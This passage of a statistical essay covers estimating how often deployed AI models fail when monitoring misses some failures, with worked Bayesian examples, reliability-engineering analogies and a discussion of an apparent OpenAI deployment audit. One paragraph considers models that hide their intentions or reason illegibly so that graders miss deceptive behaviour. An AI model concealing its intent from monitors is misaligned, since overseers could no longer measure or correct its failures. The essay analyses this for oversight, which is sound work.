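where log λ_i is a weighted sum of features that affect failures, and log[p_i/(1−p_i)] is a weighted sum of features that affect detection. The share of agentic use might go into the first sum, and the share of conversations that reviewers may read into the second. Random terms for each product allow for whatever the features leave out. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) calls attention to limitations of this model and adds constraints to the estimation to deal with them.

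Using shared distributions for λ and p across products pools their data, as the hierarchical model did for failure categories. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same approach to AI test scores. Pooling failure counts also helps compare products. If the same monitoring covers two products and detects 3 failures per million conversations in one and 12 in the other, the second fails about four times as often, whatever the value of p.

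Analysing successive periods takes more care when one failure leads to others, as when users share a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) examines epidemics, in which each period's expected cases depend on the previous period's. When an analyst ignores under-reporting and fits a model of this dependence to the recorded cases, the estimated dependence falls as under-reporting gets worse. A developer who made the same mistake would underestimate how fast the prompt was spreading.

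### Computing the posterior

Hierarchical versions of the model have no closed-form posterior, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, a study of tuberculosis in Brazil, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019) use the thinning result because, they warn, sampling every true count as another unknown is likely to make the chain move slowly. The chain samples only the rates and detection probabilities, with the detected counts as Poisson(nλp), and the analyst then draws a missed count from Poisson(nλ(1−p)) for each sampled pair.

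λ and p remain correlated even after the true counts are removed. Suppose the developer detects 300 failures in 100 million conversations. The detected rate λp is then 3 per million to within about 6%, but p = 0.9 with λ = 3.3 fits as well as p = 0.1 with λ = 30. The plausible pairs form a long, narrow, curved ridge. A sampler that updates λ and p in turn can change each by only about 6% at a time without leaving the ridge. Its steps go in both directions, so it needs hundreds of them to get from one end to the other. A short run may explore only part of the range, which would lead the analyst to understate the uncertainty.

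Sampling λp and p instead of λ and p removes most of the difficulty, because the data narrow the estimate of λp but barely affect that of p. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves, can also help. It cannot sample whole-number unknowns such as true counts, which is another reason to sum them out first.

### Reported assaults at US colleges

Bradshaw and Blei applied such a model to sexual assaults reported to US colleges, which must publish the number each year. The data cover 1,973 institutions from 2014 to 2019, and 42% of the annual records show no reports. Total reports rose by nearly half between 2014 and 2018, while student numbers barely changed. The rise could mean more assaults or more willingness to report them.

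No complete count of assaults exists for any college, so Bradshaw and Blei took priors for the incidence of assault and the probability of reporting from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which also asks people about crimes they did not report to the police. The incidence prior centred on 4.1 assaults per 1,000 students a year, with half of the probability between 2.3 and 7.4. The reporting prior centred on 22%, with half of the probability between 10% and 43%. Each college had its own incidence and reporting probability, which depended partly on features such as its size and the share of its students receiving federal low-income aid.

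The estimated incidence stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000, while the estimated reporting rate rose from 17.3% in 2014 to 24.2% in 2018. Bradshaw and Blei conclude that better reporting is the more likely explanation for the rise in reports. However, their priors favoured that answer, because they allowed a college's odds of reporting to deviate by about 65% in a typical year, but its incidence by only about 10%. The model also passed checks against reports held back from the fitting, but those checks test the product of incidence and reporting rate, so they can't confirm the separate estimates.

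The results for single colleges show why the detection probability matters when a count changes. Randolph College had four reports in 2019 and the University of South Carolina-Columbia had five, but their estimated reporting rates were 53% and 14%, respectively. If the true number of assaults stayed the same, the chance of a higher count in a later year would be 13% at Randolph and 42% at South Carolina. Likewise, an AI developer with two products would have less reason for alarm if the failure count rose slightly for the one with poorer monitoring.

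### What the model assumes

The thinning result requires monitoring to catch or miss each failure independently. Suppose instead that a classifier works all month or is broken all month, with equal probability. At 10 failures per million conversations, the average number detected in a million conversations is still five, but the chance of detecting none rises from 0.7% to about 50%.

The detection probability p does not have to be constant. If it varies from one failure to another, the detected count is still Poisson, with the average p in the formula. Problems arise when that average changes. Suppose monitoring catches half of the failures in a chat application and a tenth of those in other companies' products, and each source accounts for half of the failures. The average p is 0.3. If the second source grows to 90% of failures, the average drops to 0.14, and the detected count falls by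 more than half even though the model fails as often as before.

Detection may also depend on severity. Suppose that of every ten failures, one is severe and detected with probability 0.9, and nine are mild and detected with probability 0.2. A third of the detected failures will then be severe, and dividing the number of detected severe failures by the average p of 0.27 would overstate the severe rate by a factor of more than three. The severe rate can also be understated, since someone who obtains dangerous instructions from a model has no reason to report it. Giving each severity class its own λ and p solves the problem if the developer knows enough about detection in each class.

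The calculations above also assume that λ and p are independent in the prior. This is doubtful when a developer uses the same grader before and after release, because the failures the grader misses lower both p and the forecast. The prior should then make high values of λ more likely when p is low, and three detected failures would indicate a higher failure rate than the mean of 8.3 per million.

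## Why counts alone cannot separate a low failure rate from poor detection

With three failures detected in a million conversations and a flat prior on the detection probability, the developer's 90% range for the failure rate was 2.5 to 19 per million. If detection were perfect, the developer could narrow that range as far as it liked by watching more conversations, but when the detection probability is uncertain, the range soon stops narrowing.

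### One detected rate, many explanations

The detected count follows a Poisson distribution with mean nλp, so its probability depends on the failure rate λ and the detection probability p only through their product. A detected rate of 3 per million could come from a true rate of 3 per million with every failure detected, or from a true rate of 300 per million with 1% detected. Both combinations give every possible count the same probability, so no test on the counts can favour one over the other. The same is true of any values of λ and p with the same product, so the two parameters are not identifiable from the counts alone.

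Breaking the counts down by day doesn't help separate a low failure rate from poor detection, because each day's count also depends only on λp. The variance of the counts doesn't help either, because a thinned Poisson count is still Poisson, with variance equal to its mean, whether monitoring catches every failure or one in a hundred. Waiting for late reports can complete the observable count, but Stoner and Economou (2019) point out in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* that this total may still be lower than the true one.

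### The posterior after unlimited use

Suppose the developer watches so many conversations that it knows the detected rate exactly, and call that rate t. Then p must equal t/λ, and because p cannot exceed 1, λ must be at least t. Changing variables in the joint prior from λ and p to λ and t divides the density by λ, which leaves

density of λ ∝ prior(λ) × prior_p(t/λ) / λ, for λ ≥ t

In the running example, prior(λ) is proportional to λe^(−0.2λ) and the prior on p is flat. The factor λ cancels, so the density of λ is proportional to e^(−0.2λ) above t. The failure rate is therefore t plus an exponential variable with mean 5. Because an exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, the failure rate still has a standard deviation of 5 per million even with unlimited data.

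If the detected rate stays at 3 per million, the developer's belief about λ develops as follows:

| Conversations watched | Failures detected | Mean of λ | Standard deviation | Central 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 7.1 | 1.8 to 24 |
| 1 million | 3 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 19 |
| 10 million | 30 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 18 |
| Unlimited | 3 per million | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 to 18 |

Nearly all the learning happens in the first million conversations. With perfect detection, the standard deviation would be 1.9 after the first million and would keep shrinking towards zero.

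### A lower bound without an upper bound

The limit λ ≥ t holds for any prior, since missed failures can only add to the detected ones. A similar bound holds for finite data. If the developer detects 30 failures in a million conversations, the usual 95% lower confidence limit for a Poisson mean puts the detected rate above 21.6 per million, and the true rate is at least as high as the detected rate. As long as the 30 failures are real, the developer can conclude that its forecast of 10 was too low without knowing anything about p.

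No count of detected failures is enough on its own to show that the true failure rate λ, measured per million conversations, is low. Three detected failures in a million conversations are the expected count if λ is 3 and detection is perfect, but also if λ is 100 and the detection probability p is 0.03. An upper bound on λ requires a lower bound on p. If monitoring catches at least one failure in five, a long-run detected rate of 3 means that λ is at most 15. But after only one million conversations, three detections give a 95% upper limit of 7.8 on the detected rate, which raises the bound on λ to 39.

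Counts alone can therefore show that a pre-release estimate was too low, but showing that it was too high also requires outside evidence about detection. This is true even when no failures are detected during a period.

### How the prior decides the rest

A prior whose total probability is one always gives a usable posterior. As far as calculation goes, then, Dennis Lindley was right that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty" in the Bayesian approach (1971, cited in San Martín and González, 2010). But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch": for some quantities, the posterior is identical to the prior. In the running example, one such quantity is the missed rate, λ(1−p), whose distribution the counts left unchanged in the previous section.

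The counts still change beliefs about λ and p, which can be misleading. With a flat prior, the median of p is 0.5. It falls to 0.46 if the long-run detected rate is 3 per million, and to 0.13 if that rate is 0.5 per million, even though nobody has tested the monitoring in either case. The prior puts λ at about 10 failures per million, so a very low detected rate makes poor detection more credible.

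Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, shows how to separate the contribution of the data from that of the prior. The analyst first uses the prior alone to compute the mean of λ for each possible detected rate t, then averages those means over the posterior for t. Here the mean of λ given t is t + 5. The data determine t, and the 5 comes entirely from the prior.

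In a more complicated model, it may not be obvious which conclusions come from the prior. Comparing the prior with the posterior is an unreliable check because, as *Discussion on identifiability and Bayesian inference* (2022) notes, the two can differ for a parameter that is not identifiable and can largely coincide for one that is. The paper also describes data cloning, in which the analyst copies every observation many times and refits the model. If the developer copies its first million conversations a hundred times, the standard deviation of the detected rate falls from 1.7 to 0.17 per million, but that of λ falls only from 5.3 to 5.0. The copies add no information about failures, but refitting the model with them shows which uncertainty more data of the same kind would remove.

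### Prior knowledge and complete counts

Simplifying the model, for example by assuming that monitoring catches every failure, can make it identifiable. Gustafson calls this model contraction and cautions that it can introduce dubious assumptions. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes a softer option, which is to use a prior that makes large departures from the assumption unlikely without ruling them out.

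For a long-run detected rate of 3 per million, different priors on p lead to these final beliefs about λ:

| Prior on p | What it expresses | Mean of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | No knowledge of detection | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Beta(4, 8) | Monitoring caught 3 of 10 known failures | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| Beta(31, 71) | Monitoring caught 30 of 100 known failures | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| Beta(9, 1) | Confidence that monitoring catches about 90% | 3.4 | 0.5 |

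A hundred known failures reduce the uncertainty far more than unlimited counts can. The last row has the smallest standard deviation, but its estimate is reliable only if the confidence behind it is justified. If the monitoring catches 30% of failures, the true rate is 10 per million. A developer with the Beta(9, 1) prior would assign a probability of about 1 in 20,000 to a rate at least that high, and further counts would never correct the mistake.

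Reviewers can avoid this dependence on opinion by finding every failure in a random sample of conversations, since p then equals 1 for that sample and it measures λ directly. But they would have to read a very large number of conversations. At 10 failures per million, a complete review of 100,000 conversations should find one failure, which would reduce the standard deviation in the first row only from 5.0 to 4.4. A review of a million conversations that found ten failures would reduce it to 2.8. The sample must also resemble the rest of the traffic, which is doubtful if reviewers can only read conversations that users choose to share.

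Stoner and colleagues had to rely on a prior for the detection rate in their study of tuberculosis in Brazil, because no complete counts existed for the 557 regions they analysed. The World Health Organization had estimated that the national surveillance system detected 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. The 95% intervals were wide, and the one for 2013 ran from 73% to 99%. The researchers converted these figures into a normal prior for the log-odds of detection, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a 95% range of about 77% to 94%. They then increased the standard deviation to 0.6, which widened the range to about 70% to 96%.

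The prior on the average detection rate was widened because of simulations in which the true counts were known. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the model's 95% intervals began to contain the truth too rarely once the prior's centre was wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Coverage was worst when the prior was narrow and far from the truth. In one simulation the true average detection rate was 50%, and a wide prior centred on about 65% still gave good results because the posterior moved towards the truth. The posterior could move because the model also included covariates and assumed how they affected detection.

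In further simulations, Stoner and colleagues varied the strength of the prior and the share of counts that were complete. A stronger prior and a larger share of complete counts both reduced the error in the estimated true counts, but the larger share reduced it more and did not bring the risk of bias that came with a stronger prior.

According to the model, tens of thousands of cases in Brazil may have gone unreported each year. This was still a fairly easy case to correct, because detection rates of 70% and 96% imply multiplying the recorded count by about 1.4 and 1.04. If an AI developer knew only that its detection probability lay between 5% and 50%, the multiplier could be anything from 2 to 20.

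### Covariates that affect only one side

The Poisson-logistic model from the previous section is meant to separate λ and p by using features that affect them. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) points out that, without some further assumption, perfect detection is always a valid solution, with the true rate equal to the detected rate.

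Suppose the developer employs one reviewer in the first month, two in the second and three in the third, and the detected rate rises from 2 to 3 to 4 per million. The logistic model fits these numbers exactly in two opposite ways:

| Reviewers | Detected rate | Better detection: λ and p | More failures: λ and p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 and 1/3 | 3 and 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 and 1/2 | 6 and 1/2 |
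| 3 | 4 | 6 and 2/3 | 12 and 1/3 |

Every logistic explanation has a mirror image of this kind, in which the effects on detection change sign and the failure rate changes to keep the expected counts the same. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Papadopoulos and Silva that, to choose between the two, the analyst must know the direction of at least one effect on detection or have a covariate that affects detection but not failures. The developer here could reasonably assume that hiring reviewers doesn't make the model fail more often, which leaves λ = 6.

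Even then, the answer depends on the assumed shape of the detection curve. The logistic curve assumes that each extra reviewer multiplies the odds of detection by the same factor, here 2. Two other standard S-shaped curves, the complementary log-log and the log-log, fit the same three detected rates exactly but give failure rates of 4.8 and 8.1 per million. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals only once per site. Simulations in *Estimates from non replicated population surveys* show that abundance estimates can vary greatly and depend heavily on the choice of curve.

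The estimates are also noisy. Brennan and colleagues simulated datasets of 50 observations, with one covariate for λ and a separate one for p. The 95% interval for the covariate's effect on detection always included zero, however strong the true effect was, so the analyst could not tell whether the covariate improved or worsened detection. Gustafson found a similar problem in a study design with two imperfect medical tests and two groups of people. The model is identifiable whenever the groups differ in how common the condition is. But with 2,000 people, an average prevalence of 30% and a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups, the typical error in the estimated prevalence was about 12 points.

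Putting a covariate in the wrong part of the model can be worse than leaving it out. In a simulation, Stoner and colleagues swapped the two covariates, using the detection covariate to explain the true counts and the true-count covariate to explain detection. The resulting model did worse than one with no covariates. They suggest omitting any covariate whose role is in serious doubt. In AI monitoring, the share of agentic use is such a covariate, because long sessions with tools may both cause more failures and make them harder to notice.

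### Counting the same failures more than once

Repeated counts of the same failures provide information about detection that counts of new failures do not. If there are N fixed failures and each scan catches each one independently with probability p, the counts have a mean of Np and a variance of Np(1−p). The variance divided by the mean is 1−p, so p can be estimated from the mean and variance of the counts.

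Ecologists use this idea to estimate animal populations without marking individuals. Royle (2004), in *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts*, notes that estimates from repeated counts are very unstable when p appears to be low. His remedy is to count at many sites, assume that the numbers of animals at those sites follow a common distribution, such as a Poisson, and estimate its mean together with p.

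Royle simulated surveys of 20 sites with five visits each and about 40 birds in total. When observers detected half of the birds present, the root-mean-square error was 5.4 birds. When they detected a quarter, the median estimate was 41, close to the truth, but the root-mean-square error was 30. An older method, which puts a flat prior on the detection probability and does not model how numbers vary across sites, gave a median estimate of 19 when observers detected a quarter of the birds. Its 95% intervals contained the true number only 18% of the time.

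*spAbundance* (2023), which presents software for modeling imperfectly detected counts, states that observers in bird surveys must visit at least some sites more than once to separate abundance from detection. An AI developer could imitate these repeat visits by scanning the same stored conversations several times. New conversations from later months do not count as repeats, because they contain different failures.

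The method depends on small differences in scatter. With ten failures and p = 0.3, the counts have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.45. With 20 failures and p = 0.15, the mean is the same and the standard deviation is 1.60. A disturbance that makes the counts slightly more variable can therefore double the estimated number of failures. Even 50 scans would measure the standard deviation only to within about 10%. In *On the robustness of N‐mixture models*, Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018) found that double counting and unmodelled changes over time in population size or detection could cause large biases, even when they were too small for goodness-of-fit tests to reveal.

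A grader with fixed blind spots causes an error in the other direction. If it always detects the same three of ten failures and misses the other seven, every scan returns a count of three. Because the counts don't vary, the method estimates the detection rate at 100%.

In *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018) advise researchers who need absolute numbers to collect additional data on the detection probability, p. Researchers who need only relative numbers can, in their view, use ordinary Poisson regression with covariates to control for detection.

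### When the forecast and the count share a grader

A developer whose forecast matches its deployment count may feel that the agreement settles the matter. Whether it does depends on how the developer obtained the two numbers. If the same grader labels the test conversations and the deployment conversations, and catches a share p of the failures in both, then

observed rate / forecast rate = (λ in deployment × p) / (λ in testing × p)

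and p cancels. Agreement shows that the failure rate carried over from testing to deployment. It validates the forecast of the detected rate but contains no information about the true one. If both numbers are 5 per million, the true rate is 5 with a perfect grader and 50 with a grader that catches one failure in ten. Further releases with equally good agreement would leave both possibilities open.

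Williams and colleagues compared failure rates before and after release using the same fixed graders. This is the right design for testing a forecasting method, because changing the graders would add a difference unrelated to the forecast. They state that their rates are the outputs of these graders, which OpenAI had validated but which may be imperfect. A small forecasting error therefore does not imply a small error in the estimate of the true failure rate.

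The risk of mistaking poor detection for a low failure rate is greatest for models that conceal what they do. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on finding the model's intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. If a new model did either, the grader would miss more failures in both simulation and deployment. The forecast and the observed rate would both fall and still agree.

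Correcting only the forecast or only the observed rate for missed failures produces a different error. Suppose the grader catches half of the failures in both testing and deployment, and the forecast and the observed rate agree. A developer that doubles only the observed rate will conclude that the model fails twice as often as predicted, although the failure rate did not change between testing and deployment.

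Searches for new kinds of failure raise the same problem. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculate that any such type must be rarer than about 29 per million, assuming the audit would recognize every type that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is that their audit would have caught one behaviour, using the browser as a calculator, before GPT-5.1 was released. They call this evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common. If the audit cannot recognize a type of failure, the detection probability p is zero for that type, and finding no cases puts no limit on how often it occurs.

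## What a period with no detected failures shows

Suppose the developer in the running example records no failures in the first million conversations. With perfect detection, its estimate would fall from 10 failures per million to 1.7, and every further million conversations without a failure would lower it again. With imperfect detection, the zero could also mean that the monitoring doesn't work. The more confidently the developer can rule that out, the further its estimate should fall.

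### The rule of three

If m independent trials each have a small probability q of failing, the probability that they all pass is about e^(−mq), as with the test conversations in the first section. This is 5% when mq is about 3. So if no trial fails, 3/m is a 95% upper bound on q, because with a higher q, at least one trial would have failed more than 95% of the time. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule of three to medical readers in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommend it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, if they have treated more than 30 patients.

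*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used by radiologists causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

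The same reasoning works for imperfect detection. If the developer knows p, the chance of detecting nothing is e^(−npλ), so the 95% upper bound on λ, in failures per million conversations, is

3/(np)

After a million conversations with no detected failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million if monitoring catches every failure. If it catches one in five, the upper bound is 15 per million, so the developer can't rule out its forecast of 10 per million.

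Poor detection also weakens predictions. With a flat prior on λ, after n million conversations with no detected failure, the probability that the next x million contain no failure, detected or undetected, is np/(np + x). This equals one half when x = np. After a million conversations with no detected failure, there is therefore a 50% chance that the next million contain no failure if detection is perfect. If p is 0.2, the same chance applies to only the next 200,000.

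The Bayesian bound depends heavily on the prior, even among priors meant to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues find that a flat prior gives almost exactly the rule-of-three bound for the contrast agent. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near zero, lowers the bound by about a third, and more extreme priors in the same family can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

They recommend a prior based on actual knowledge instead. For the new agent, they suggest a mean of 0.15%, equal to the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the upper limit is 0.11%, about one sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. This low limit depends on a belief that nobody stated, because the beta distribution that fits these two modest-sounding judgements gives a probability of about 66% to rates below one in a million.

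Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper bound as a cautious estimate in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her calculated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate and 5.3% using the mean of their posterior. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it uses the upper bound on an old model's failure rate as the baseline for a new model, because an inflated baseline makes the new model look better.

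### The chance of silence when detection is uncertain

When p has a Beta(α, β) prior, the probability of silence at a given λ is the average of e^(−nλp) over that prior:

P(k = 0 | λ) = ₁F₁(α; α + β; −nλ)

For large nλ, this is approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × (nλ)^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers. With a known p, the probability of silence falls exponentially as exposure grows. With a beta prior, it falls only as a power of the exposure. However many failures occur, silence remains fairly probable if p is below about 1/(nλ), and the prior probability of such a low p is roughly proportional to (nλ)^(−α).

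For the flat prior, α = 1 and the probability of detecting no failures is very nearly 1/(nλ). At the forecast rate of 10 failures per million conversations, this probability is 10% after one million conversations and 1% after ten million. If the developer knew that p was 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.7% and about 2 in 10²².

Under the flat prior on p, the rule of three's 95% upper bound on λ becomes 20/n, because the probability of detecting no failures falls to 5% when nλ = 20. For a known p of 0.5, the bound is 6/n. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the flat-prior bound to 100/n, but the known-p bound only to 9.2/n. If monitoring has caught three of ten known failures, which gives the Beta(4, 8) distribution used earlier, the 95% bound is about 12/n.

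### What unlimited silence leaves

To find where the estimate ends up, multiply the Gamma(s, r) prior for λ by the approximate probability of silence. The result is proportional to

λ^(s−α−1) e^(−rλ)

If s is greater than α, this is Gamma(s − α, r), with mean (s − α)/r. The mean does not depend on n or the number of silent conversations, so more exposure cannot reduce it. If s is at most α, the integral of the expression diverges near zero. The approximation then fails at rates around 1/n, where nearly all the probability lies, and the posterior concentrates at zero as n grows.

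In the running example, s = 2 and the flat prior on p has α = 1. As the period with no detected failures grows without limit, the posterior for λ approaches Gamma(1, 0.2), which has a mean of 5 per million and a 90% range from 0.26 to 15. The table gives the mean of λ for three states of knowledge about detection.

| Conversations without a detected failure | p = 1 | Monitoring caught 3 of 10 known failures | Flat prior on p |
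|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1.67 | 4.56 | 5.83 |
| 10 million | 0.20 | 1.12 | 5.10 |
| 100 million | 0.02 | 0.16 | 5.01 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the flat prior, most of the fall in the estimated failure rate comes in the first million conversations. After that, more conversations without a detected failure mainly reduce confidence in the monitoring. The median of p, the probability that monitoring detects a failure, drops from 0.5 to 0.14 after one million conversations, 0.02 after ten million and 0.002 after a hundred million.

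If this many conversations produce no detected failures, either the failure rate λ or the detection probability p is close to zero, and which is more credible depends on the developer's priors. A larger s means the prior gives less weight to very low failure rates, and a larger α means it gives less weight to very poor detection. Catching three known failures raises α from 1 to 4, which is above s, and further conversations with no detected failures then become evidence that the model is safe. The developer still needs far more of these conversations than with perfect detection to reach the same estimate.

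The comparison between s and α is reliable only if the prior has the right shape near zero, and the developer chose that shape for convenience. The lognormal distribution behind the running prior, with its centre at 7.4 per million and a log standard deviation of 0.8, gives less probability to rates near zero than any gamma distribution does. With that lognormal prior, as the period with no detected failures grows without limit, the mean falls only to 5.4 per million if p has a flat prior. If monitoring has caught three of ten known failures, the mean falls to 0.8 per million, where a gamma prior gives zero. Forecasting data from everyday failures can't show which shape is right for rates a thousand times lower.

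A beta prior also leaves out the possibility that monitoring has stopped working, perhaps because a software update disconnected it from the logs. Suppose the developer gives this a 5% chance and knows that p is 0.5 if monitoring works. After one million conversations with no detected failures, the mean of λ falls from 10 to 5.7. After ten million, the mean is back up to 9.7, because working monitoring would have had only a 0.15% chance of recording nothing. The developer is now 97% sure that monitoring is broken, in which case the lack of detections gives no reason to change the original forecast of λ.

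A lower bound on p prevents all of this, as it did for non-zero counts. If monitoring detects at least 10% of failures, the upper bound on λ is at most 30/n, which keeps shrinking as n grows with no detected failures.

### OpenAI's audit for new failure types

The audit described in the previous section covered about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 and found no new type of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that no new type would reach about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. That threshold depends on how many times a type must occur for the audit to recognize it.

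The rule of three would give a lower threshold of 3 in 700,000, or about 4.3 per million, but it assumes that the audit recognizes a new type from a single occurrence. Williams and colleagues require ten occurrences. They also allow for up to ten new types and divide a 5% chance of error among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. Their threshold is then the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For a Poisson count, the expected number of occurrences at that rate is 20, and 20 in 700,000 is about 29 per million.

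Perfect recognition above ten occurrences is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the audit notices each occurrence independently with probability p, and identifies a new type after noticing ten. The expected number of noticed occurrences must now be 20, so the threshold becomes 28.6/p per million:

| Chance of noticing each occurrence | Occurrences expected in the sample at the threshold | Threshold per million conversations |
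|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 143 |

A failure type just below the threshold could occur up to 29,000 times in a billion conversations if the audit detects every occurrence, and up to 143,000 times if it detects one in five. The assumed limit on new types matters much less, since raising it from ten to a hundred would raise the threshold only from 29 to about 34 per million.

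A fixed blind spot would be a bigger problem than a low p. If the audit had even a 1% chance of missing every occurrence of a given type, however many there were, no threshold would meet the 0.5% requirement, even with a larger sample.

The only evidence against such blind spots is one case, the browser-as-calculator behaviour. With a flat prior on the share of new types that the audit recognizes, one success in one attempt leaves a 5% probability that the share is below 22%. At GPT-5.4's observed rate, that behaviour would also appear about 250 times in 700,000 conversations, far more than the minimum of ten.

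### The limits of failure-free testing

Reliability engineers encountered the limits of failure-free evidence when computers began performing safety-critical tasks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, a figure that formally excludes software faults. The requirement is more modest than it looks, since it corresponds to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

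Butler and Finelli (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. A single failure would take about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to appear on one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. That less than fourfold improvement took an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed early, leaving rare ones that take longer to find and each affect reliability less. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third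 of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. This means an AI developer can give full weight to pre-update conversations with no detected failures only if the update left the failure rate unchanged.

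Getting enough exposure is easier for chatbots than for aircraft. Three billion queries without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in a billion per query, and deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. It is harder to know that none of the three billion answers was a failure. Butler and Finelli mention that testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A wrong answer about a drug dose can easily go unnoticed, while an aircraft crash rarely does. If monitoring catches one failure in five, the required exposure rises to 15 billion queries. If the detection probability p is unknown, a flat prior on p raises the requirement to 20 billion, and a prior with more weight near zero raises it further.

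Cars fall in between, since people usually notice fatal crashes but the exposure is limited. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest a likely safety target of 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile for autonomous vehicles and report that Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. Even with no fatalities, 20 million miles would support an upper bound on the fatality rate of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, 1,500 times the target.

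### Proven in use

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, contains guidance on judging existing software by its operating history, which engineers call a "proven in use" argument. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical attempt, in which a client wants to use an existing operating system for a critical function and produces logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. That is more than the 30 million failure-free hours needed to claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 10 million hours.

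Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument unless the client can show that the arithmetic applies. They find the standard's statistical annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out their own conditions. One is perfect failure detection, which means the records must include every real failure, even those masked by another fault, and no false positives. Logs with no recorded failures do not show that this condition is met, because a system whose failures all went undetected would produce the same logs.

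The mathematics does not require perfect detection. If an independent check established that the client's logs capture at least half of all failures, 60 million hours with no detected failures would support the same claim as 30 million such hours under perfect detection. The client in the example would still have enough hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the old application but occurs occasionally in the new one, a perfect record in the old application does not indicate the failure rate in the new one. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched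 on a GPS jammer.

The way people use a chatbot changes far more than the way they use an industrial controller. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, failure rates varied more within a single release than between adjacent releases, although system prompt updates and other adjustments may explain part of this. A month with no detected failures is therefore weaker evidence about the next month than the formula 3/(np) implies.

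The software must also return to the same starting state between uses, so that one use doesn't affect the next. A chatbot that begins every conversation afresh nearly meets this condition, but one that remembers earlier conversations may not. Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to be deterministic, which rules out most language models. This seems unnecessary here, since independent random outputs with a constant failure probability produce the required statistics.

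Even when all these conditions hold, the prior strongly influences the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing a complete prior distribution for convenience adds assumptions the assessor can't justify, and that with few or no failures the conclusion is very sensitive to those assumptions. They instead propose stating only the beliefs the assessor can defend and using the least favourable prior consistent with them.

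## Worst-case conclusions from partial prior beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the few beliefs an assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a target. It updates every prior consistent with those beliefs on the same data and gives the posterior least favourable to the claim that the system is safe.

### A problem from nuclear licensing

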